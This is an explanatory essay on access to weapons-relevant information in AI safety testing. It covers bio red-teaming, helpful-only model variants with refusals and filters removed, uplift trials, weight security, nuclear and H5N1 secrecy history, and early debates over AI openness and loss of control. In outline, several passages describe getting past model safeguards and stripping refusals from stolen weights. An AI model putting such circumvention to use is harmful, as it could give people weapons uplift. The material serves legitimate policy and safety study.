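# Giving AI researchers access to weapons-relevant information: the debate and its history

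## What access to weapons-relevant information means

Weapons-relevant information is knowledge, secret or not, that would materially help someone make or use a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon. Governments and scientists have argued since the 1940s over who may hold it. Artificial intelligence has widened the argument. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text that include scientific papers, textbooks and online discussions of biology. A model that can help a student with virology may also be able to help someone who wants to cause an outbreak. Leading developers now test their new models for that kind of help, which requires them to decide who may see the dangerous answers and who may use a version of the model that gives them.

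### The tester's problem

Suppose an AI company asks its model how to carry out one step in making a weapon, and the model produces a page of fluent instructions. The instructions may be correct, or they may contain a mistake that would ruin the work. Employees without training in the field cannot tell which, so the company needs someone who already knows the answer to check them.

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it behave harmfully. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that most expert red teamers lack the background to judge whether an answer about biological weapons is harmful, while most biologists have no experience getting past a model's safeguards. OpenAI worked with both groups and paired them for its most sophisticated tests.

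Writing the questions in advance makes grading easier, but the company then has a written list of the correct answers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how a model that OpenAI released in September 2026 did on 60 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and has never published them. Some of the answers are obscure to anyone outside the field, and others are familiar only to people who have tried the procedure themselves.

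Refusals make the scores hard to interpret. Developers train their models to turn down dangerous questions, and a score doesn't distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that doesn't know the answer. Astra got 63% of the 60 questions right, well under the 80% that OpenAI takes as the expert level. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, instead drops the refused questions and scores the rest. It has tested models that refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some sets. OpenAI's method gives an upper limit, since the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong, while SecureBio's assumes that the refused questions were about as hard as the others.

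A tester can avoid most of this guesswork by using an unsafeguarded variant, a version of the model from which the developer has removed the refusals, the filters or both. Developers also call it "helpful-only" or "railfree". OpenAI let SecureBio use such a variant of Astra before release. The ordinary version sometimes performs better. On a task that involved predicting how mutations affect a human protein, OpenAI's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one scored 0.40, so OpenAI reported the higher figure.

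### Four kinds of access

The word "access" covers four situations that call for different rules. In one, a researcher sees hazardous information. For example, a microbiologist in a closed room might use a confidential key to grade twenty answers from a model, then return the papers when she leaves. She may never use the model herself. The company can lock up the papers and hold her to a confidentiality agreement, but it can't make her forget what she learned.

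A researcher who uses a model variant without safeguards may learn nothing hazardous. For example, an evaluator might send a hundred questions to the public model, which declines forty, and then to the variant, which answers them all. A program compares the answers with a key, and the evaluator, a software engineer, records two percentages without understanding the answers. The company can log each question and close the account the same day. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes this as shallow access because the evaluator only sends questions and reads the answers. Deeper access lets evaluators retrain the model on their own data or inspect its internal calculations. Evaluators can find more this way, but they also have more that they could leak.

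Working scientists want a less restricted model because it gives more detailed answers. If a vaccine researcher asks why her cell cultures keep dying, the public model offers general principles, while a version for vetted laboratories goes through her procedure line by line. OpenAI sells one such model, GPT-Rosalind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies mainly on checking who the customers are, although the model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. Developers use the term "trusted access" for programmes that limit a model to vetted users. OpenAI opened its programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

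Information can also enter a model without anyone reading it. A company that owns scans of a thousand laboratory manuals, for example, must decide whether to train its next model on them. If it does, the contents may reach any user whose questions get past the safeguards. Much of the information in training data gets there without anyone making a decision about a particular book. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explained in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that models absorb virology and genetic engineering from general training data along with other subjects.

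Developers can leave material out of a model's training data, with mixed results. The makers of Evo 2, a model that learns from DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes from this result that filtering the data is not enough by itself. Information can also enter through a question. If a tester types a secret into a chat window to see whether the model will confirm it, the secret goes to the company's servers.

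One person can have several kinds of access at once. A red teamer with a doctorate in virology and an account on a version of the model without safeguards can both elicit a dangerous answer and recognise that it is dangerous. This combination makes her especially useful as a tester but also gives her more opportunity to do harm.

### Information hazards and dual use

The danger is usually called an information hazard, a term from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom set aside false information, though it also does harm.

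A data hazard comes from specific information, such as Bostrom's examples of the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard doesn't require such detail. The idea that fission could drive a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs, and when other teams hear that somebody has built one, they learn that the effort can succeed. An attention hazard can arise from facts already in print, because an adversary has to search through countless ways of doing harm, and anyone who points to the most potent few shortens the search.

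Attention hazards complicate publishing AI tests, since a public list of questions that a model must never answer also reveals what specialists consider important. Secrecy is an imperfect remedy. Bostrom wrote that clumsy suppression often backfires because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is worth having. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom thought rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

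Bostrom's paper catalogues the harms that knowledge can cause but doesn't weigh them against its benefits. A fact can therefore meet the paper's definition of an information hazard even if people should publish it.

Weighing benefits against risks is hardest for dual-use knowledge and tools, which serve both beneficial and harmful ends. OpenAI noted that a model that can interpret biological data or guide an experiment could speed up drug discovery, but could also help someone with little training recreate a biological threat. Chan and colleagues observe that weapons work and ordinary research need much of the same material and technology, so outsiders have trouble telling them apart. The vaccine researcher's question about her dying cells reads the same whoever sends it, so a filter that looks only at the wording has to treat all senders alike. This is one reason developers have begun to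 vet users.

### Tacit knowledge and uplift

How much a written answer helps depends on how much of the work people can learn from writing. Explicit knowledge can be written down, while tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put in writing. A bread recipe gives the oven temperature but cannot convey how the dough should feel. Anthropic explained that tacit knowledge in a laboratory includes the subtle visual cues that go with the timing of a reaction, and parts of a procedure that nobody wrote down.

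If tacit knowledge is a serious barrier, a model that explains textbooks well adds little danger, and strict limits on access add little safety. Chan and colleagues read the controlled laboratory studies as showing that tacit knowledge and physical execution still hold people back, with AI helping mostly in work done on a computer. By contrast, RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that safety assessments that rely on the barrier may create a false sense of security. Its evidence is past cases, including a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical work, and conversations with three models from 2024. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not measure how ordinary people perform with a model's help. Anthropic measured this in a small 2024 trial that tested eight participants on basic laboratory procedures. Those who had Claude did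 no better than those who had only the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well, which hints that the barrier may be lower than many suppose, though the trial was too small to settle the matter.

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task, or at a harmless stand-in for one, with an AI system than with the tools they already had. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) counts internet search, the open literature and community forums among those tools. If 20 out of 100 people complete a task with the internet alone, and 30 out of 100 do with the internet and a model, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. A model produces no uplift if it only repeats alarming facts that anyone can find in a minute.

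To measure uplift, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare the results. A benchmark, which scores a model's answers against a fixed key, cannot measure uplift directly. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, notes a gap between biological knowledge on benchmarks and ability in a real laboratory. Anthropic ran trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic called such written exercises imperfect proxies because they leave out materials and hands-on skill. The trials also needed two kinds of access, since participants used a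 model without safeguards and graders read the plans written with its help.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares the different ways leading organisations use the word "uplift". Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, apply it to any improvement in human performance, whereas the UK's AI Safety Institute applies it to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the change from one version of a model to the next, with no human participants. Even under a single definition, the amount of uplift depends on who the users are. A novice, a specialist and a state laboratory start with different capabilities, and Chan and colleagues want testers to report uplift separately for each.

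### Weights and safeguards

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can modify the model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot cut off their access. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and let people use the models through a service, an arrangement that researchers call structured access.

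Such a service has two layers of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the model, so they are part of the weights. System-level safeguards are separate programs that monitor or block inputs and outputs. Anthropic uses filters that scan questions and answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful content. At OpenAI, a blocked response also triggers an automated review, followed by a human review when necessary. A thief who copied the weights would get the model without the filters and could try to train the refusals away.

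Developers can remove either a model's refusals or the filters around it and keep the other. Customers of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 get a model that still refuses weapons requests, but OpenAI runs no automatic filter that blocks its answers in real time. When SecureBio tested Astra's capabilities, OpenAI switched off the production filters and also supplied a version without the refusals of biological requests.

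### Two errors

A rule about access can let in someone who misuses or leaks what they receive. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator's notes on a filter's weak points could reach an adversary, and that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. They consider leaks unlikely and expect that personnel screening, temporary accounts and audit trails can contain most of the risk. The same rule can also exclude someone whose work would have reduced the danger. An evaluator who gets only the public model may miss an ability the model has, and the developer may then release it believing it is safe.

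A rough calculation shows why cautious rules are attractive. Let *p* be the chance that an applicant misuses or leaks the information, *H* the harm if that happens, and *B* the benefit if it does not. Admitting the applicant makes sense when *p* × *H* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *B*. If *H* is a thousand times *B*, the chance of misuse or a leak has to be below about one in a thousand, and few vetting procedures could establish that. But if the applicant would find the flaw that makes an epidemic possible, *B* is about as large as *H*, and admitting them is worthwhile even if vetting leaves a fair amount of doubt.

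Nobody observes *B* for the people a company turns away. A leak can also stay hidden, but if it is discovered, investigators can date it and usually identify who was responsible. Nobody can point to a flaw that was never found, including the rejected tester who would have found it, because finding it required the access. An official can expect an inquiry after approving the wrong person, but will seldom hear again about refusing the right one.

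Bostrom's 2009 draft of *Information Hazards* adds a reason to distrust the gatekeepers' judgement. It quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's argument, about secrecy in national security, that many insiders get their power chiefly from access to secrets and so readily see publication as a threat. Bostrom thought that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge and that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing. The draft also allows that some future discoveries could cause an existential catastrophe if misused, and AI developers have been least willing to take that risk with biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

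Some of the drawbacks of such caution can be measured. OpenAI checks how often its models refuse harmless requests as well as how safely they handle harmful ones. Those checks cover only questions that someone asked, so they miss scientists who gave up on the model and evaluators who never had an account.

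## Before AI: nuclear secrets and the bird flu papers, 1946 to 2012

Writers on AI have drawn particularly on two earlier decisions by governments and scientists about who could hold weapons-relevant information. In 1946 the US Congress made almost all knowledge of atomic energy secret by law and set rules for who could see it. In 2011 American officials asked two research groups to remove the methods from their papers on bird flu, then spent three months looking for a way to share those methods with only some scientists.

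### Secret from birth

Physicists began nuclear secrecy on their own initiative. Early in 1939, weeks after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, Leo Szilard of Columbia University began urging colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their results so that Nazi Germany could not use them. The first attempt failed, partly because of poor communication with the French group. By June 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing fission papers before publication. It sent the sensitive ones to a few researchers, and journals were to print them later under their original dates so the authors would still get credit. Arvin Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, notes that the government neither asked for this arrangement nor took part in it.

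One of the withheld papers reported a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Quist suggests that their bomb project might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result.

When the army took over the American project in 1942, it enforced a "need to know" rule that limited each person to the information their job required. Quist records at least one case in which the rule significantly delayed the work, and an allegation that it nearly led to an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

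After the war, Senator Brien McMahon drafted a bill that would have left basic nuclear science open and restricted only the related technical information. Congress had trouble drawing a line between the two, and early in 1946 news broke of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law that August, instead created a broad category called Restricted Data. It covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Congress replaced the Act in 1954 and explicitly added weapon design to the definition.

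An official must decide to classify an ordinary government secret, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Specialists therefore call it "born classified". A physicist without clearance could in theory work out a piece of weapon design at home and then have no right to keep her own notes. The law allows her to have the idea but forbids her to pass it to someone without authorisation.

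The government has seldom used this power over private work. Under rules from 1998, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can decide that privately created information is Restricted Data. The first such decision, in 2001, covered a laser method of separating isotopes. Restricted Data can also stay secret longer than other classified information. The Department of Energy explained in a 1995 pamphlet that Restricted Data stays secret until a reviewer releases it, while other classified information becomes public automatically on a set date or after a set event unless someone exempts it.

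A person needs a clearance and a work-related reason to see Restricted Data. Under the U.S. Code's title on *The Public Health and Welfare*, the government investigates the applicant's "character, associations, and loyalty" and must then determine that access will not endanger the common defence and security. If the investigation raises doubts about loyalty, the FBI takes over. The 1946 Act had similar provisions. The law does not require officials to weigh what the applicant could contribute, but in wartime it allows people to start work before the investigation ends if the programme would otherwise suffer.

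Congress loosened these rules in 1954 because it wanted companies to build nuclear power stations. From 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge, gave permits to firms that needed Restricted Data for civil purposes. The Commission also introduced an "L" clearance for less sensitive material, alongside the full "Q" clearance.

### The Progressive case

Private publishers usually complied when the Atomic Energy Commission objected. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine cut them and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

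In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, resisted the government's attempt to stop it from publishing an article in which Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, explained how the hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the same information. The government replied that some of it was new, and that public facts could become secret when combined. Bethe gave evidence for the government. Morland and the editors turned down the security clearances they needed to attend the closed hearing in their case, because accepting would have restricted what they could write. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then could not tell their clients what they had heard.

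In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren stopped publication of Morland's article about the hydrogen bomb. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of gifted scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He also gave weight to the expertise Morland had needed to tell which facts mattered and to ask the right questions, even if the facts were public.

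Warren based his decision on what he called a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could restore it. Wrongly allowing publication might open the way to a thermonuclear war, and that harm would be irreversible. This resembles the calculation for admitting a doubtful applicant, with a harm so large that almost any chance of misuse is too high. Warren put no figure on that chance, and without one the argument could justify suppressing almost any technical article about nuclear weapons. The injunction achieved little. Others published essentially the same information while the appeal was pending, and the government dropped the case.

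### The Nth Country Experiment

The government's own laboratories could test whether secrecy about bomb design kept countries from building a bomb. In the early 1960s, American analysts used the phrase "Nth country" for whichever state might get the bomb next. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon from open sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, has collected what little the government has released about the project.

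Livermore set up the experiment with some of the care of a modern uplift trial. The physicists could use published literature and the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because facial expressions might have told them whether they were on the right track. They also recorded what they had known about nuclear weapons beforehand and any possible security leaks they found, which gave the laboratory a rough baseline.

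All three held Q clearances, although the laboratory did not intend to show them any secrets, because their own design would be Restricted Data as soon as they produced it. When they toured to present their work, their audiences needed clearances too. A biologist who tests an unsafeguarded AI model may be in a similar position. Even if the company tells her nothing hazardous, her sessions with the model may produce information that she and the company then have to protect.

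The laboratory had planned on one year, but the project took three person-years and ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test of the design. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, told audiences with security clearances that the experiment had succeeded. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank saying that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

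Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubted this in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012). He pointed to a critique by two Livermore scientists in the original report. Their calculations, which used codes the young physicists lacked, disagreed with some of the physicists' figures, and they thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein found no evidence in the released pages that the design would have worked, apart from Dobson's memory of Frank's remark. The briefing report that the National Security Archive has since published includes Frank's own statement, made at the time, that the experiment was a success. This strengthens the case that the design would have worked, but censors have removed the technical findings that could settle the question.

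The three physicists were like the control group in an uplift trial, which has only the internet. Livermore had no second group with access to classified documents, so the experiment cannot show how much time the secrets would have saved. If their design was sound, the secrets could have saved a capable team at most about three person-years of work, the total the physicists needed without them.

When someone in the audience asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. Livermore hired selectively, especially its postdoctoral researchers, and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because they found it more interesting. The Livermore critics remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

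Frank said most technical people would find it much harder to transfer the knowledge and understanding behind the bomb than the public imagined. Others later called this kind of knowledge tacit knowledge. After the war, many people had believed that a spy could carry the secret of the bomb to another country on a few sheets of paper. The physicists had also produced only a paper design. An appendix to their report estimated that a plant to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million, and that running it would take several hundred people and $10 million a year.

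The Department of Energy still withholds the list of publications that the physicists used, although every item on it was public. The list is an example of what Bostrom called an attention hazard, because it would show someone trying to design a weapon which of thousands of papers to read.

### The bird flu papers

In the Progressive case, the Federation of American Scientists had warned that the same conflict could arise over other technologies. Warren repeated its example, recombinant DNA research, in his ruling. The federation said this research, which combines genetic material from different sources, might one day reveal means of destruction too dangerous to publish while also raising questions that the public needed to discuss. In 2011, two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus came close to fitting that description.

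H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it have died. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans in flu research. They wanted to learn whether H5N1 could evolve in nature to cause a human pandemic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, the NIH did not know that the results could be misused until the groups submitted their papers, Fouchier's to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

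The government turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which it had set up in 2004, after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001 and scientists feared that officials would start censoring research. The board could only give advice, and only when asked. In the autumn of 2011 its members agreed unanimously that the risks of publishing the two papers in full outweighed the benefits. On 20 December the government told the researchers and the journals that the board recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the details that would allow someone to repeat the experiments. Officials said they were working on a secure way to give those details to people with a legitimate need for them.

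No system existed for distributing sensitive information to genuine researchers, although John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, had proposed one in 2007 after studying a similar scenario. He told a reporter that his group had informed the board, to no effect, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* in January 2012. Paul Keim, the board's chair, said that working out how to distribute such information was "not our job". The editors of both journals wanted to know how genuine researchers would get the missing details before they decided whether to cut anything.

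Board members defended their recommendation in *Science* at the end of January and compared their situation with that of physicists in the 1940s. But the board's task was much harder. Breit's committee had circulated papers among a small number of physicists, many of whom feared the same enemy. The flu researchers and health officials who might need the H5N1 details worked all over the world, some of them for governments that distrusted the United States.

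### Why the channel failed

American export controls cover information as well as equipment. They exempt fundamental research, but only if scientists share the results openly. Fouchier and Kawaoka lost the exemption when they reluctantly agreed to limit who saw their methods. They then needed licences to send the details to a few foreign colleagues, though they would not have needed any to publish them. NPR's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* reported in April 2012 that the foreign experts at the board's second meeting could read the revised papers only after the American and Dutch governments had issued licences. They read paper copies, which they had to return.

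Officials also had to consider the countries that supplied virus samples. In May 2011, after years of negotiations, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) had adopted an agreement under which countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and receive a share of the benefits of research on them. If the United States withheld the results from countries that had supplied samples, those countries might stop sending samples, which would weaken the surveillance meant to give early warning of a pandemic.

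The WHO brought 22 people to Geneva in February 2012, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), which reprints the official statements, reports that the group discussed who would qualify to receive the details through a restricted channel, which organisation would decide, how to send the details securely, and whether the recipients would keep them confidential.

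The group concluded that nobody could answer these questions in time, and that redacting the two papers was therefore unworkable. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing parts anyway, because the methods were not new. On public health grounds, the group preferred full publication after a safety review and a campaign to explain the research. Many of its members were flu specialists or were directly involved in the work, so they may have given more weight to the benefits than the American board, which also included experts in law and security.

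The board met again on 29 and 30 March. Michael Imperiale, one of its members, told NPR that officials now said legal and security obstacles ruled out sharing the papers with only some people. That left the board to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The evidence had also changed, because the researchers had revised their papers and clarified their findings, and the board heard unpublished data on the spread of the virus and a classified security briefing.

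NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. The majority thought the papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term, since neither seemed to describe a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters believed Fouchier's paper did describe one and could help someone misuse the research directly. They also expected less benefit, because laboratories were not equipped to spot such a virus in time.

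It is hard to tell how much the lack of a channel for sharing sensitive findings selectively affected the result. Imperiale's account suggests that it mattered a great deal, but the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the board never stated how much weight it gave each reason. The majority and minority agreed that such a channel was needed, and the board again urged the government to build one.

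The Department of Health and Human Services accepted the new advice in April. Fouchier had to wait longer because the Dutch government had not lifted its own export restrictions, but both papers eventually appeared. *Nature* had meanwhile commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. Its editors then announced that they would no longer consider removing key details from any paper or sharing them only with selected readers, though they could still reject a dangerous paper.

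### Reviewing research before it starts

The board had long argued that somebody should look for such problems before the research begins, because few good options remain once a manuscript is ready. On 28 March 2012, the day before the second meeting, the White House issued a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning life science research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm. Federal agencies had to identify which of the projects they funded or carried out involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, then check those projects for seven kinds of experiment, such as those that make a pathogen spread more easily.

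If a project met the definition, the agency had to agree with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risk. They might change the experiment, add security or settle in advance how to publish the results. If that was not enough, the agency could classify the research, stop paying for it or ask the researchers to redact their paper. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NIH found 785 projects that used the listed agents and decided that ten were of concern, seven of them on influenza.

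The small number suggests that agencies could apply the policy without delaying much ordinary research. But the policy covered only federally funded research. It also kept voluntary redaction as an option, though officials told the board that same week that they had no practical way to share redacted material.

### From papers to models

Vetting worked in both cases when the group was small. Livermore could clear three employees and control whom they talked to, and the WHO could put 22 people in a secure room with the full papers. But flu surveillance required laboratories in many countries to have the details for years. Nobody had the authority to decide which laboratories had a legitimate need or to investigate their staff. A test of loyalty to the United States, which is central to a nuclear clearance, would have made little sense for a health official in a country that had supplied the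 virus.

Structured access gives an AI company an advantage over the officials of 2012, because a virologist abroad can use the model without receiving a copy of it. She can still copy its answers, which the law may treat as exports if they contain controlled information. Under American rules, even sharing such information with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. A company that releases the model's weights, much like a journal that has printed a paper, can no longer control who has a copy.

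Redaction is harder with a model. Board members could read two manuscripts in full and mark the passages they wanted removed. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so even careful testers may miss some of the information the model contains.

Livermore's supervisors hid their reactions because even a small hint might have helped the physicists, but a chatbot will identify which part of a user's plan looks wrong unless its safeguards prevent it. It can also sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones, the skill Warren saw in Morland's article. The success of three highly selected physicists in the 1960s is therefore little guide to what a less able person could do with such help.

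Plutonium and enriched uranium are expensive and difficult to make, so a government could lose control of a bomb design and still have years to respond. Biology offers less of this protection because technology has made experiments easier to reproduce. A mistake about who should see a biological method could therefore matter more than the same mistake about a bomb design, even though American law treats the bomb design far more strictly.

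The 2012 policy depended on reviewers who could read a proposal and predict roughly what the experiment would produce. Developers of general AI models can't rely on such predictions, because they learn much of what a model can do only by testing it after training. A dangerous ability may therefore exist before anyone has decided who should be allowed to look for it.

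## Early AI risk writing and the question of openness, 2011 to 2018

Bostrom's 2011 catalogue of information hazards included knowledge about weapons. Over the next seven years, people who wrote about the risks of AI worried mostly about information that would help someone build an AI far more capable than any human, including source code, algorithms and the ideas behind them. They feared that such a system might escape its makers' control or give its owners enormous power. AI researchers published most of this information freely, and the writers disagreed about whether researchers should stop.

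### "Should AI Be Open?"

In December 2015, a group that included Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that everyone would be able to use whatever the group developed. When Levy asked whether that would help a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that society keeps its bad members in check because most people are good, and that many AIs would similarly stop the occasional bad actor. He worried more about a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong.

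The blogger Scott Alexander (2015) objected within the month in *Should AI Be Open?*. He imagined a group in 1920 who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, and that blows up half the world if the builder makes a mistake, then post the instructions to every household.

Alexander worried little about Dr. Evil, since he did not expect anyone to be able to control a superintelligent AI at all. His essay instead describes a race between Dr. Good, who spends years testing an AI before running it at full power, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, so Dr. Good's best hope is a head start. The careful side might get one if the best researchers joined it, but would lose it by publishing its research. The most careless person in the world would then set the pace, because that person will always be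 the first to use a new design.

Alexander stated the argument's two assumptions. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to superhuman ability very quickly. The other is that such an AI would be hard to control. He accepted that OpenAI's plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy, since many people would then have AIs of similar strength. But he thought the danger of a monopoly was too small to justify the gamble, because governments break up companies that grow too powerful.

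Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was campaigning for the public to know how AI works and what it is used for. In March 2016 he answered Alexander's essay in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted overwhelming public opposition to large, secret AI projects. He began with the amount of computing that the first human-level AI would need. Alexander's parable is weak on this point, because if an AI runs only on a vast and expensive collection of computers, most people who download its code can do nothing with it.

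OpenAI's founders were less committed to openness in private than Altman's promise suggested. Willison (2024) quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, accepted much of Alexander's case. Sutskever wrote that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, releasing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment.

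### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which circulated in 2016 and appeared in the journal *Global Policy* the next year, was the first thorough academic treatment of the question. He mostly used "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas, but he described it as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree. A laboratory can publish its code and hide its plans, for example, or do the reverse. Even the most open companies could have gone further, for instance by putting webcams and microphones in their offices so that outsiders could follow the work. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) complain that policymakers and scholars still treat AI as either open or closed, though different parties control its components, from computing power to labour.

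In the near term Bostrom favoured almost any increase in openness, because free software and ideas reach more people at little cost. He made an exception for the code for autonomous weapons, since releasing it seemed undesirable, and he had not heard anybody call for it. But he did not think such exceptions would make much difference, because basic AI research produces general methods with a very wide range of uses.

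His main worry was the longer term, when developers might be close to building superintelligent AI. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ only in their computing power and data, so more of them end up close behind the leader. If making the system safe takes six months of work that nobody can begin until the rest is finished, a developer two years ahead can do it and stay in the lead, but one who is a month ahead will lose the lead to a rival who skips the work. The same thing happens if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

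A larger field also makes it more likely that somebody will be reckless. If each rival has an independent 5% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 5% with one rival and 64% with twenty. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them, and it also holds for weapons knowledge. Bostrom gave a biological example in which engineering a destructive microbe becomes cheap while protection against it stays prohibitively expensive. If enough independent groups can make one, somebody eventually releases it through an accident, blackmail or war. He used the example to argue that a world with many centres of power might be dangerous after superintelligence arrives, not to discuss what an AI system might tell its users.

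*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay that drew on both Alexander and Bostrom, applied the racing argument to OpenAI. It argued that OpenAI had become a credible rival to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which gave DeepMind more reason to hurry, and that OpenAI's published results could help competitors who cared less about safety than either laboratory did.

Openness makes it harder for one small group to monopolise advanced AI, which was Musk's stated reason for wanting it. Bostrom agreed, but pointed out that openness can also help small groups overtake large ones. A footnote in his paper gives a simple model. Suppose an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. A researcher working alone for *y* years finds each idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A team of *n* people finds each idea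 with the higher probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*), so its chance of finding them all is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times the lone researcher's.

If *r* is 0.1 and the work lasts one year, a team of ten is about 7 times as likely as a lone researcher to find one idea, but about 290 times as likely to find three. Complete secrecy therefore favours the large team, because every group has to find all the ideas itself. If everything except the last idea is public, the team's advantage shrinks to roughly the ratio of their sizes. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic. He also noted that openness would favour the rich and powerful if computing power, rather than ideas, were scarce.

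He was sceptical of Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who build on the same public code may all copy its flaws, and then every AI could fail in the same way.

### Letting outsiders work on safety

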